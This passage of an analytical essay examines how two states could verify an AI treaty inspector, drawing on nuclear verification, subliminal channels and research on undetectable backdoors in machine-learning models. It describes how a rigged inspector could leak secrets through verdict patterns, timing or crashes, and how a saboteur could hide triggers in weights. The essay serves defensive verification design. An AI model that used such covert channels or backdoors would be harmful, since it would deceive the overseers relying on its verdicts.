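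If A supplies ten copies and B uses one at random and dismantles the other nine, A has at best a one in ten chance of getting a doctored machine into use undetected. Its chance of doing this at three inspections in a row is at most one in a thousand. To reduce the risk to 1 per cent at a single inspection, A would have to supply a hundred copies and B would have to dismantle ninety-nine. MacArthur and colleagues warn that random selection becomes cumbersome and expensive when taken this far.

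But if B could spot a doctored chip only one time in ten, A would do best to doctor all ten copies. A would then escape detection if B missed the doctoring in all nine spares, which has a probability of 0.9⁹, or about 39 per cent.

Suppose the fault is in the design that both sides approved, so all ten copies contain it. B dismantles nine, confirms that each matches the blueprints, and puts the tenth into use. The chance that a faulty machine reaches use is 100 per cent, however many copies A supplies.

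An AI model's weights are part of the shared design, so ten copies of the inspector would contain the same file, and comparing the files' fingerprints already shows whether anyone has altered a copy. Random selection therefore helps check the inspector's chips, circuit boards and cables, but it cannot reveal a backdoor that somebody put into the weights during training.

### The trouble with electronics

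Cankaya's *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III* describes how hard B's work would be even for the hardware. Researchers have sabotaged a chip during manufacture by changing the distribution of dopants, the impurities that control how silicon conducts electricity. They added no circuits and left the layout alone, so the change was nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Cankaya says that nuclear researchers have tried and failed for three decades to build electronics that both sides can trust. He quotes a review of the field that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system.

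Researchers who run warhead experiments also doubt that information barriers can be fully verified. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) concludes that the absence of backdoors in an information barrier "may never be satisfactorily proven". Princeton University (2020) rates the authentication and certification of information barriers as extremely difficult. These are judgments about existing methods, not proof that the problem is insoluble. But they come from people who would have liked to solve it, and who were considering devices far simpler than an AI model.

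The instruments that states have used under treaties needed much simpler electronics. Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems*, explain that New START, the US–Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, permitted only simple neutron counters, which inspectors used mainly to confirm that an object was not nuclear. Inspectors checked that a counter responded to a known radioactive source but did little to check its software for tampering. Vavrek and colleagues expect that a treaty requiring direct measurements of warheads would need much stricter checks, and they call authentication an open problem.

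Alexander Glaser's group at Princeton tried to get around the problem by using old chips. In *Hardware Security at the Limit* (2018), Glaser argued that further cuts in nuclear arsenals would require trusted systems for measuring warheads. He and Moritz Kütt then built an information barrier around the 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple II home computer. Its designers had no reason to plant a backdoor for a warhead inspection forty years later. The 6502 also has only a few thousand transistors, which are large enough to examine under an ordinary microscope.

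No useful AI inspector would fit on such a chip. The 6502 can address 64 kilobytes of memory, and even a small language model with a billion weights, at one byte each, would need about 15,000 times as much. A and B could still apply the same reasoning to the model by starting from weights published before either state thought of the treaty. This would make a backdoor aimed at their agreement less likely in the base model. They would still have to train it to read command logs, and a saboteur could add the backdoor during that training.

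### Comparing warheads without recording the secret

Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method in *Nature* in 2014 that never records secret information, whereas an information barrier records it and then hides it. Their method compares an object with a template, which is an item that both sides accept as genuine. Yan and Glaser (2015), in *Nuclear Warhead Verification*, distinguish this approach from measuring an object's attributes, as the AVNG did.

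The host sends neutrons through the template and through the object under inspection, with a set of detectors behind each. The detectors contain tiny droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons hit them. Before the test, the host secretly loads each detector with enough bubbles that a real warhead would bring its total to about 1,000. A detector where a real warhead would produce 300 bubbles starts with about 700, and one where it would produce 450 starts with about 550. Because all the detectors end at about the same total, the inspector learns nothing about the warhead's shape or materials.

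If a fake produces 400 bubbles at the first spot, the total there is about 1,100 instead of the expected 1,000. Counts of this size normally vary by about √1,000 ≈ 32, so an excess of 100 would stand out.

A dishonest host could load the detectors to suit the fake, with 600 bubbles at that spot. The inspector therefore waits until the host has loaded two sets of detectors, then chooses at random which set goes behind the template and which behind the object. A host with a fake needs a different set for each, so it has a one in two chance of being caught in each round and only about a 3 per cent chance of getting through five. An honest host that placed a genuine warhead slightly crooked would reveal part of the warhead's outline to the inspector, because the counts would no longer cancel.

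Philippe and Glaser (2014) favoured detectors without electronics because such detectors avoid the difficulties of an information barrier. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) reported a laboratory version tested on metal cubes. Kemp and colleagues at MIT proposed scrambling the measurement physically. The Federation of American Scientists' *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads* quotes them as saying that their method "does not rely on electronics or software". In their simulations of a Soviet warhead, two 21-second measurements exposed a set of standard fakes more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

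Later experiments gave up some secrecy. In *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019), the host places a filter in the neutron beam to disguise the warhead's signature. The filter should protect most, but not necessarily all, of the useful information. The two sides would have to agree on a minimum number of neutrons reaching the detector, because the host could otherwise make the filter too thick to measure anything through. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* adds an information barrier made of analog circuits, which avoids digital chips that nobody can fully inspect. The system distinguished highly enriched uranium from a depleted uranium fake with high confidence.

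Comparison is far easier for AI models than for warheads. A fingerprint can show that A's model is the same as one both states have already accepted, and it reveals nothing useful about the weights. But the states first need a genuine template. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) suggests taking a random warhead from a deployed missile during a surprise visit, because a country that relies on nuclear deterrence has to put real warheads on its missiles. B could similarly fingerprint whatever model it finds running in A's command centre. This would be less reliable than with missiles, because A could replace the model within seconds when the inspectors arrived.

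A and B also cannot use comparison to judge whether an officer's approval was genuine. The physicists' method works because two genuine warheads of the same type should match almost exactly. Two genuine approvals may have little in common, so a mismatch between them would not show that either was false.

### What an AI inspector could borrow

The nuclear record helps more with the inspector's hardware than with its judgment. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* treats any chip that a state did not make itself as untrusted, even after inspection. It proposes repeating the same computation on several machines from different makers and comparing the results. A and B could each supply a computer, run the same inspector on both inside A's facility, and release a verdict only if the two agreed, allowing for harmless differences in how the chips round numbers.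 A single doctored computer could then block a verdict but not change it. This would not catch a fault in the inspector's weights, because both computers would give the same wrong answer.

The states could share their fingerprints in a similar way. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) proposes combining American and Russian hash functions, the formulas that turn data into a fingerprint, so that neither country has to rely on the other's mathematics. This would suit A and B, since a saboteur would have to defeat both formulas at once to substitute another model.

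Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is fairly optimistic about applying nuclear experience to AI. He finds that the strongest inspection systems in nuclear arms control have had no known major failures and all grew out of weaker ones. He recommends starting with a limited system that states can expand later. But he is writing about checks on the specialised chips used for training AI. The nuclear successes he cites came mostly from declarations, counting, satellites and simple measurements, so they provide little support for trusting a machine that has to interpret what people meant.

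A and B could still follow his advice by giving the AI as little to do as possible. Luke thought the AVNG succeeded partly because its designers had a narrow problem, with three properties to measure and the need for a barrier already settled. Much of the checking under the strike-order treaty could be equally narrow. A short program that both sides can read could check whether every order has an approval attached and count how many orders one officer approved per minute. If the states set a limit, such as five a minute, the program could show a green or red light based on the log, much as the AVNG did with a spectrum. The AI would then need to examine only the cases that a fixed rule could not decide, such as whether a list of targets was really an order.

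## What theory says a verdict can leak

The study of hidden messages in arms-control data began with a plan for counting missiles. Gustavus Simmons (1998), in *The history of subliminal channels*, recalls that in 1978 the United States was considering a way to show the Soviet Union how many Minuteman missiles it kept in a field of 1,000 silos without revealing which silos held them. According to *Nuclear Command and Control*, a textbook chapter on security engineering, giant trucks would move 100 missiles at random among the silos, and observers could not tell a loaded truck from an empty one. A Soviet sensor in each silo would send Moscow one bit, through an American monitoring station, indicating whether a missile was there. A digital signature on each message would assure Moscow that the Americans had not forged it.

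Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories, found that the signature could carry hidden bits that the Americans could not detect. About ten bits would be enough to identify a silo, since ten bits can distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 silos. Moscow could then have aimed at the 100 full silos instead of all 1,000.

Klaus Schmeh reports on ScienceBlogs (2018) that experts had already approved the protocol when it reached Sandia, which was only helping with the hardware. The National Security Agency accepted that the attack worked in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent. The United States never used the plan, apparently because of its cost. One of Schmeh's readers doubts that Simmons remembered the treaty and the type of missile correctly. Any such error would not affect the cryptography, which later papers set out in detail.

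### Closing the signature

States A and B would need signatures too, so that B can check that A has not changed "not compliant" to "compliant" in transit. According to Simmons, by 1998 the most popular signature schemes could each conceal a couple of hundred bits. At 200 bits per signature, 200 signed verdicts could carry 40,000 hidden bits, so keeping each verdict short would not prevent a large leak.

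Simmons explains in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* that if a message has r bits of protection against forgery and someone secretly uses l of them, only r − l remain. With 20 bits, a forger has about a one in a million chance of guessing a valid message. If ten of those bits carry a hidden message, the chance rises to one in 1,024. B might accept that risk for the location of a command post. A message with a few hundred bits of protection could lose ten without becoming noticeably easier to forge.

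A can defend itself by insisting on a signature scheme that allows only one valid signature for each verdict. A can then check the signature with the public key and know that nobody could have varied it to send a hidden message. *Nuclear Command and Control* recommends such a scheme wherever hidden messages would be unacceptable.

*Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature* (Desmedt, 1988) describes a more active role for the host, which passes messages between the inspection equipment and the other state and changes the random numbers in them on the way. This destroys any information hidden in those numbers, but the receiver can still confirm who sent the message, and the host cannot forge one. The sender could still hide a little information in its public key, though it publishes the key only once.

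A Sandia paper, *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, went further and claimed a complete technical solution. The solution would chain together separate authentication channels so that each party had to trust only the part it had contributed, and nobody could forge data undetected unless all the parties conspired. But the paper assumes that the equipment collects the right data and that cheating can happen only afterwards. For A and B, the equipment is the inspector, so the solution would protect a verdict after the inspector issued it but would not ensure that the verdict was true.

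### At most 317 bits

Suppose A and B have dealt with the signature, and the inspector can release only "compliant", "not compliant" or "no finding". Each verdict then carries at most log₂(3) ≈ 1.58 bits. A series of n inspections can produce 3ⁿ different sequences of verdicts, so it carries at most n × log₂(3) bits. For 200 inspections the limit is about 317 bits, or roughly 40 8-bit characters of text. This limit holds however cleverly B's engineers have rigged the inspector, because they cannot send more distinct messages than there are sequences.

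The bound should reassure A about some of its secrets. A small language model with a billion one-byte weights contains 8 billion bits, and stealing it through verdicts would take about 5 billion inspections.

Other secrets are much shorter. Seven verdicts could identify one silo in a thousand, since they have 3⁷ = 2,187 possible combinations. Many encryption keys are 256 bits long, and the verdicts from 200 inspections would be more than enough to carry one. If B had recorded years of A's encrypted radio traffic, that key could let B decrypt all of it.

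A rigged inspector would have to look honest. If a third of its verdicts were "not compliant", A would soon reject it. But it could give 196 verdicts of "compliant" and four of "no finding" without anyone thinking it strange. There are about 64.7 million ways to place the four among the 200, so their positions could carry almost 26 bits, enough to pick out a square about 400 metres across in a country the size of the United States.

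An honest inspector can also leak information if B chooses what it inspects. Suppose "no finding" is the usual result at a command post that does not use AI. B could request inspections of one post after another and map which units use AI, even if every verdict is true and there is no hidden channel. A and B could reduce this problem by choosing sites at random and fixing the inspector's questions in the treaty, but B could then no longer follow up a suspicion.

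### Delays, refusals and breakdowns

The figure of 317 bits holds only if B learns nothing except the verdict. If the verdict can also arrive at any minute within an hour, there are 3 × 60 = 180 possible outcomes, or about 7.5 bits per inspection. Two hundred inspections could then carry about 1,500 bits. Desmedt warns that defences for the digital content of a message do nothing about small variations in timing, which need a separate remedy. Shumailov and colleagues expect AI models to have the same problem and also to leak through power use and electromagnetic emissions. The size of those leaks can't be calculated by counting outcomes and has to be measured by testing a working system.

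If the inspector can also crash, B sees one of four results instead of three, and the limit for 200 inspections rises from 317 bits to 400. If the crash produces one of ten error codes, there are thirteen results and the limit is about 740 bits. B's engineers could have built the inspector to crash when it reads something interesting.

A and B could close most of these routes with a simple box between the inspector and the outside world. The box would release the verdict at noon, regardless of when the inspector finished. If no valid verdict had arrived by then, the box would send "no finding". B would therefore receive one of three messages, always at noon.

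This gives A an easy way to cheat. If A expects a bad verdict, it can cut the power at 11.55 and B will receive "no finding". Desmedt noticed a similar ambiguity in his own scheme, where stopping the exchange sends one bit. The host can see the exchange stop, but the receiver cannot be sure who stopped it. The treaty would need a limit on inconclusive results, after which human inspectors could visit. It would also need a limit on outright refusals, for A's sake as well as B's, because if A turns inspectors away only from its most sensitive sites, B learns which sites those are.

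An inspector that reported only violations would be even worse. Shumailov and colleagues describe a regulator and a company that agree on a model to check whether the company stores private user data dangerously. Both receive the model's output only if it is "YES". That may be reasonable if the company has little reason to sabotage the model. For A and B, silence could mean that A had complied, that the inspector had crashed or that A had unplugged it.

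### A model as the trusted third party

A short verdict does not help B if it is wrong. Traditionally, two parties who want a correct answer about private data, without showing it to each other, find someone they both trust. The sealed model that Shumailov and colleagues propose, which they call a Trusted Capable Model Environment, would fill this role. They set three requirements:

- Statelessness. The model keeps nothing from one use to the next. Otherwise something it read in A's logs in March could affect its verdict in June, and A could never be sure which secrets a verdict might reveal.
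- Controlled information flow. The parties can verify that the agreed model, prompt and limits are the ones in use.
- A trustworthy and capable model. It has to do the task well enough to satisfy everyone, in the way that everyone expects.

They say that all three are only partly achievable at present. A would benefit most from statelessness. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) illustrates the value of a promise to forget with a spy who wants to sell a list of agents. The buyer will not pay before reading the list and has no reason to pay afterwards. If the buyer could prove that it would forget the list, the spy could let it read the list first. The paper suggests running AI models in secure enclaves, protected parts of a processor that hide their data from the machine's owner and can prove which program they are running. It also lists attacks that have extracted data from enclaves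 by observing timing and memory use, so the promise to forget depends on the chip's security.

Cryptographers have methods that need no trusted third party. In multi-party computation, the parties exchange scrambled data and jointly compute an agreed result without seeing each other's data. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of two companies that want to know how many age groups they both sell to. Each writes its age groups as a row of ones and zeros, and the protocol counts the shared groups without showing either company the other's row. Privacy depends on mathematical assumptions or on the parties not colluding.

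The drawback is that someone has to write the task as a circuit of simple logical steps, and the computation required grows with the circuit's size. This would work for counting how many orders an officer approved in a minute, but nobody knows how to write a circuit to judge whether the officer thought about them, short of converting an entire AI model into one. Zero-knowledge proofs, in which one party proves a claim about its own secret data, have the same difficulty. Shumailov and colleagues therefore recommend cryptography for small, well-defined tasks and AI models for messy ones.

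Their own test shows why the division matters. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, a thousand small coloured networks and asked whether each colouring was valid, meaning that no two linked points shared a colour. The model recognised only 14 per cent of the valid colourings, and 17 per cent of its "YES" answers were wrong. It did better when it wrote a program to check the colouring. Today's models are far stronger, so the percentages are out of date. The prompt may also have confused the model, since it numbered the colours from 1 to 3 and then gave an example containing a colour 0. A and B's engineers could make a similar mistake in a treaty prompt.

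### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party, the prover, convince another, the verifier, that a claim is true without revealing anything else. True claims pass, false ones almost always fail, and the verifier sees only what it could have produced by itself. The physicists' method for comparing warheads applied the same idea to neutron measurements.

Such proofs could remove the need for B's equipment in A's command centre. A would run the agreed inspector on its own computers and send B the verdict, with a proof that the inspector had produced it from logs matching A's earlier fingerprint. But these proofs are slow to produce. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that one system takes about 15 minutes to prove a single run of a language model with up to 13 billion weights. At that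 speed, one machine would need about 104 days to prove the checks on 10,000 log entries, with one run per entry. That may be tolerable for a treaty, since A could split the work among several machines.

Anchuri and colleagues have a method that takes milliseconds. The prover commits to every number in the model's calculation, and the verifier checks a few of them along a random path from the output back to the input. The method works well for catching a prover who has substituted a different model, but it is not zero knowledge. Here the input is A's log, so B would see pieces of what A wants to hide.

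Even a perfect proof would show only that the agreed model answered "compliant". Suppose A and B want more, and the treaty counts an approval as real if a panel of retired officers would consider it real. The proof would then have to cover the panel's opinions as well as the computer's calculations. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) studies this kind of problem. One of its examples is an employer who needs to know whether a worker is fit to work at heights, which depends on a doctor's judgment of medical records that the employer should not see.

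They call the outside judge an oracle and write the claim as

there exists w such that Dᶠ(x, w) = 1

Here x is the public conclusion, w is the secret data, f is the oracle and D is the procedure that consults it. For A and B, x is "compliant", w is the logs and f is the panel. Chiesa and colleagues prove that no zero-knowledge method works for every claim of this form, even if the verifier's check can take much longer than the original computation. The result also holds under a weaker standard of privacy, which lets the verifier learn part of the secret as long as it cannot recover a complete w that would pass.

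The proof uses an enormous table of random zeros and ones. The prover claims that some row contains only zeros, and the secret is which row. A cheating prover picks a row at random, pretends that it is all zeros and otherwise behaves as an honest prover would. About 37 per cent of the time the real table has no all-zero row, so the verifier should reject the claim. But the prover sends the same messages as it would if the chosen row were all zeros. The verifier can tell the difference only by looking up that row, which requires knowing the secret.

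B would be in a similar position. To find out whether A had invented the panel's answer, B would have to ask the panel, and the question would contain the log. However, the theorem assumes that the oracle's answers are random, and officers' opinions follow patterns. The theorem therefore rules out a universal method but does not show that A and B's treaty is unworkable. It also does not apply where the judge is a fixed AI model that both sides have, because running that model is an ordinary calculation.

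Chiesa and colleagues extend the result to debate, in which two AIs argue opposite sides before a weaker judge. A and B might like this arrangement, since each could supply one of the debaters. But if both debaters read the logs, B's debater can pass the secrets to the judge. If only A's debater reads them, B's debater and the judge together can do no more than a single verifier could, so the theorem still applies.

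A and B can get round the theorem if the oracle signs its answers. A puts its questions to the panel and keeps a private record of every question, answer and signature. It then proves in zero knowledge that it holds a record in which all the signatures are valid and the answers support "compliant". B never sees the questions. Mathematically, this requires only a fingerprint formula for which nobody can find two files with the same fingerprint. It is harder to find a panel that will read A's logs, sign only its genuine opinions and keep its signing key safe. If A and B could agree on such people, they would need an AI inspector much less. They could give the signing key to a secure enclave instead, but then both would have to trust the chip.

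### Verdicts and reasons

All these methods protect A by giving B as little information as possible, but governments usually want more. DeSutter, who ran the US State Department's verification bureau from 2002 to 2009, describes its compliance assessments in The Foreign Service Journal (2009). Each assessment sets out the issue, the treaty obligations and the suspicious actions, then gives a finding. Where the facts or obligations are unclear, the finding includes a caveat such as "likely violation".

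The reasons for a verdict matter most when the two sides disagree about what the treaty means. After the INF Treaty, the United States learned of SS-23 missiles that the Soviet Union had not disclosed during the negotiations. DeSutter recounts a dispute over who "possessed" them. The Americans later found that each missile had a connecting section that would let it carry a nuclear warhead. If a machine had reported only "not compliant", the Americans could not have cited the connecting section as evidence, and the Soviet Union would have had no specific claim to deny.

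According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, verification is meant to deter violations by threatening discovery and to build confidence by demonstrating compliance. A bare verdict could probably deter violations, but it is much less suited to building confidence, because a verdict of "compliant" will do little to reassure a government that already distrusts the inspector.

Letting the inspector attach one of 20 agreed reasons to "not compliant" would make 22 messages possible and raise the most that 200 inspections could carry from 317 bits to 892. A single hundred-word explanation in free text could carry nearly 3,000 bits, even if it used only letters and spaces. The extra leakage therefore seems acceptable for a short list of reasons but far too great for free text.

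A could receive the full explanation without exposing its secrets, since the explanation would describe A's own records. A could then answer an accusation, but it would also learn how the inspector reaches its verdicts. B could hold a fingerprint of the explanation, so that A could not rewrite the explanation later. But a fingerprint is a few hundred bits long, and a rigged inspector could word the explanation so that the fingerprint carries a hidden message. To prevent this, A should add its own random number to the explanation before anyone computes the fingerprint, much as Desmedt's host alters the random parts of a message.

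If the dispute continued, A could show the explanation to a few people from B. Most inspections would still reveal only 1.58 bits, and A would release more only after an accusation. But B would then have a reason to want false accusations, since each one would let B see some of A's records. The treaty would have to limit how many explanations B could demand in a year, and B would have to choose which accusations to use them on.

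## What theory says about proving a model has no hidden behaviour

A short verdict limits how much the inspector can leak, but it does not protect against a model trained to misjudge certain cases. States A and B would each like proof that the other's engineers have not trained it to do this. An older form of the problem exists in ordinary software, where someone can read every line of a program and still miss a planted flaw.

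As with the British and Norwegian software, the weak point is the compiler, which translates readable source code for the machine. *Reflections on Trusting Trust*, Ken Thompson's 1984 Turing Award lecture, describes how to attack it. An attacker alters the working copy of a compiler so that it adds a flaw whenever it translates a chosen program, such as the one that checks passwords. The altered compiler also adds the alteration whenever it translates a new version of itself, so the flaw survives every rebuild even if the compiler's source code is clean.

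According to Schneier on Security's *Countering "Trusting Trust"*, Thompson tried this on an experimental victim and could log in with full privileges and no password. The victim noticed nothing, even after examining the machine instructions, because the compiler had also rigged the tool used to examine them. The lecture's subtitle suggests that it may be "more important to trust the people who wrote the software", which A and B cannot do.

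*Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2005) describes a good way to check a compiler for hidden sabotage. The checker compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, independent compiler. This produces a new compiler that should behave as the source code specifies. The checker then uses the new compiler to compile the same source code again, and compares the output byte for byte with the suspect compiler. If the suspect has not been tampered with, the two files should be identical. To pass this test, a saboteur would also need to have planted a matching trick in the second compiler.

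Evron (2009) pointed out on a security mailing list that this still leaves a regress, because each verifier must itself be verified. Wheeler replied that "compiler" could reasonably include many of the other components that need checking.

Training an AI model is like compiling a program. The training examples and settings are the source code, the training software and chips are the compiler, and the weights are the unreadable result. A and B could either examine the weights or repeat the training and compare the results.

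### Undetectable backdoors

Examining a model's weights can fail completely to reveal hidden behaviour. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that hires an outside firm to build a model for approving loans. The firm keeps a secret key that tells it how to get any application approved by changing a few digits. The bank tests the model's accuracy and finds nothing wrong.

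Goldwasser and colleagues define an undetectable backdoor by comparing two ways of producing a model. An honest procedure trains a model h, while a dishonest one produces a model h̃ and a key. Anyone with the key can turn an input x into a very similar input x′ for which h̃ gives the opposite answer. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can tell h̃ from h noticeably better than by guessing. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. Goldwasser and colleagues prove two versions of the result.

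| What the checker has | Models covered | Assumption | What no efficient checker can do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The model's answers to any questions | Any classifier | Some calculations are easy to do but hard to reverse | Find a single input on which the honest and tampered models differ |
| All the weights and the training data | Two kinds of network with one hidden layer and random features | Certain problems about lattices, or about finding hidden patterns in random networks, are hard | Tell a tampered model from an honest one |

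The assumptions are standard in cryptography, and newer encryption methods also rely on the lattice problems. Under the first version, B could question its copy of the inspector for years and learn nothing about a backdoor. The weights might reveal something odd in the model, but B still could not find an input that triggered it. The second version is worse for B because even the weights look normal. The saboteur can use the agreed training method and data, and needs to tamper only with the random numbers.

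The second version does not cover an inspector that reads command logs, because such an inspector would have many layers. Developers also train most networks at length from random starting weights, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their hidden backdoors would survive that training.

In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) extend the result to a class of deep networks and a different kind of misjudgment. Even unlimited computing power could not reliably detect their backdoor. They also report that one of the 2022 backdoors gives its owner little advantage, because an outsider without the key can produce stronger attacks. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the result to language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues consider its methods far from practical.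 In that work, even honest models must contain deliberately scrambled circuits, which A and B could ban.

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, prove that no detector can work against every attacker without some knowledge of the attack, unless the set of possible inputs is very small. They add that detection can succeed in particular cases. Their result rules out a general test that could clear any model A and B might build, but it does not show that a saboteur could hide a backdoor in their inspector.

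### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) look for a way to remove hidden behaviour from AI models without first detecting it, much as people wash their hands without checking for germs. They start with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for 15 per cent of inputs. Suppose B wants 20 + 30 and suspects that a saboteur has rigged that very sum. B picks a random number, say 7, and asks the program for 20 + 7 and 30 − 7. B then asks it to add the two answers, 27 + 23, and gets 50 without ever asking it for 20 + 30.

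B never asks the question that the saboteur rigged. All three answers are right about 61 per cent of the time (0.85³). If B repeats the process 101 times with new random numbers and takes the most common result, the chance of a wrong answer falls to about 1 per cent.

The method works because the structure of addition lets B replace one question with several random ones. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues prove similar results for cases where the true answers nearly follow a linear formula, a polynomial or certain simple decision rules. A and B could use these results for a numerical score, but nobody knows how to split the question of whether an officer's approval was genuine into questions about other, random approvals.

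A cruder method adds small random changes to the input and averages the answers. For a log, this might mean rewording it several ways and taking a majority vote. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that averaging can neutralise a backdoor if the defender knows roughly how large a change triggers it. But a saboteur who knows how large the defender's random changes will be can design a trigger that survives them. More training may not remove the backdoor either. The researchers prove that anyone can rewrite a network so that the standard training method leaves it unchanged, although B would notice that the weights had not moved.

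### Catching the trigger when it appears

B could check whether the particular log given to the inspector is a trigger, instead of clearing the whole model. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. An attacker chooses a model, then receives a randomly chosen trigger and alters the model so that it gives the wrong answer on that trigger, but on no more than a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender sees either the original model with an ordinary input or the altered model with the trigger, and has to say which.

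The defender's best strategy is to predict the answer from the model's answers to other inputs. If the prediction and the model disagree, the input is suspicious. With unlimited computing, the best confidence the defender can guarantee is about

1 − c × d × ε

where c is a constant and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different patterns that type of model can fit. If the formula gives less than one half, the defender can do no better than guess. Rare backdoors are easier to catch, because they leave more of the other answers intact. But for a network with a billion weights, d is probably at least a billion, so the guarantee would cover only backdoors that affect far fewer than one input in a billion.

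Christiano and colleagues show that a defender with realistic computing power can succeed for any type of model that a program can learn efficiently from examples. Under cryptographic assumptions, such a defender cannot succeed for general circuits, and a large language model is probably closer to a general circuit. The game also favours the defender because the trigger is chosen at random. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that hiding a backdoor would be too easy if the attacker could choose the trigger, and a saboteur working for A or B would choose it.

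### Checking how the model was made

If A and B cannot prove that the finished model has no backdoor, they can still restrict how one gets into it. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, lists the possible routes. A saboteur can put wrong answers in the training examples, craft special inputs, rig the random numbers or change the weights directly. The backdoor can also depend on a secret supplied while the model is running, or on an outside service. A and B can block the last two by reading every prompt and cutting the inspector's outside connections.

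Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues suggest that several parties generate the random numbers together, so that no one can rig them. A and B could each choose a secret number and publish its fingerprint, then reveal the numbers and add them. If A chose 412 and B chose 873, they would keep the last three digits of the sum, 285. Neither could steer the result, because each had to choose before seeing the other's number. The numbers would have to be much longer than this, since anyone could work out a three-digit number from its fingerprint by trying all thousand. The treaty should also treat a refusal to reveal a number as a breach, because whoever reveals second already knows the result and might refuse in order to force a new draw.

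This shared number, called a seed, would determine the starting weights and the order of the training examples. The two states should publish a fingerprint of the training data before they draw the seed. Otherwise a saboteur who knew the seed could choose examples to suit it.

The remaining check is for each side to repeat the training on its own machines. If A's and B's weights have the same fingerprint, nobody changed them by hand. This applies Wheeler's method to a model and also protects against a doctored chip on one side.

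Repeating the training requires both sides to have all the data, and A may not want to hand over real command logs. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a way round this. The trainer would publish fingerprints of the data, starting weights and design, then publish more as training went on. A checker would pick steps at random, and the trainer would prove in zero knowledge that it had done them correctly. Devices on the network cables would help show that the training took place.

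Nobody has built this system, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that a proof of concept would take about 36 months. The design does not yet cover reinforcement learning, which developers often use to improve a model's reasoning. A random check of steps, like a sample of company files, would probably miss a single step at which A had replaced the weights. A and B would do better to repeat everything they can share and use the proofs only for examples that must remain secret.

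### Why two chips train two different models

Repeating a computation exactly is difficult because computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. AI chips keep more digits, but they split each sum into thousands of parts, and different chips combine the parts in different orders.

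These differences accumulate over millions of sums. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that models trained on different types of Nvidia chip can be about equally accurate overall yet give very different answers to individual questions. Even running a single trained model under different conditions can change its accuracy by up to nine percentage points, according to measurements cited in *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026).

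For A and B, any difference in the weights would defeat the comparison, because changing even one bit changes the fingerprint completely. B would see that its result did not match A's but could not tell whether the cause was rounding or sabotage. The states could agree to accept small differences, but a saboteur might then hide a backdoor within the tolerance.

A training run can give the same result every time on one machine and still give a different result on another. *OPEN-1B* (2026) calls repeatability on one machine determinism and repeatability across machines bitwise reproducibility. Developers have largely achieved determinism. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, made the entire training system for its V4 model deterministic, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report that determinism adds 1.6 to 8.2 per cent to training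 time for a model with 7 billion weights on eight Nvidia H100 chips. They warn that the slowdown would be much greater for one common way of dividing a larger model among chips, unless new software is written.

A and B need the second property because each wants to use chips it trusts. Progress on it is recent. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) obtained identical results from three generations of Nvidia chips, but only for one type of calculation in already trained models. *OPEN-1B* goes further, with software that lets anyone use Nvidia chips, Apple chips or ordinary processors to check any step of the Open-1B model's initial training. *CertiSum* (November 2026) claims identical training across platforms and different ways of dividing up the work.

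*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact repetition of large models a "tractable engineering problem", which seems right. The hardest case for the United States and China may be getting identical results from an Nvidia chip and a Chinese one. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured rounding effects on both Nvidia and Huawei chips but did not remove them, and *OPEN-1B* does not list Huawei's AI chips among those it supports. Each side could instead check the training on ordinary processors, which would be much slower but might be fast enough for a small inspector. Exact repetition would also help them recompute an inspector's verdicts later.

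### What repetition would prove

Matching fingerprints would show that this model came from this data, this code and this seed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats this as separate from showing that the model has the properties the parties want. If the training data contained examples planted to create a backdoor, both sides would reproduce it. The paper also lists an unsolved problem that affects partial repetition, which is how to detect data and code designed to fool the check.

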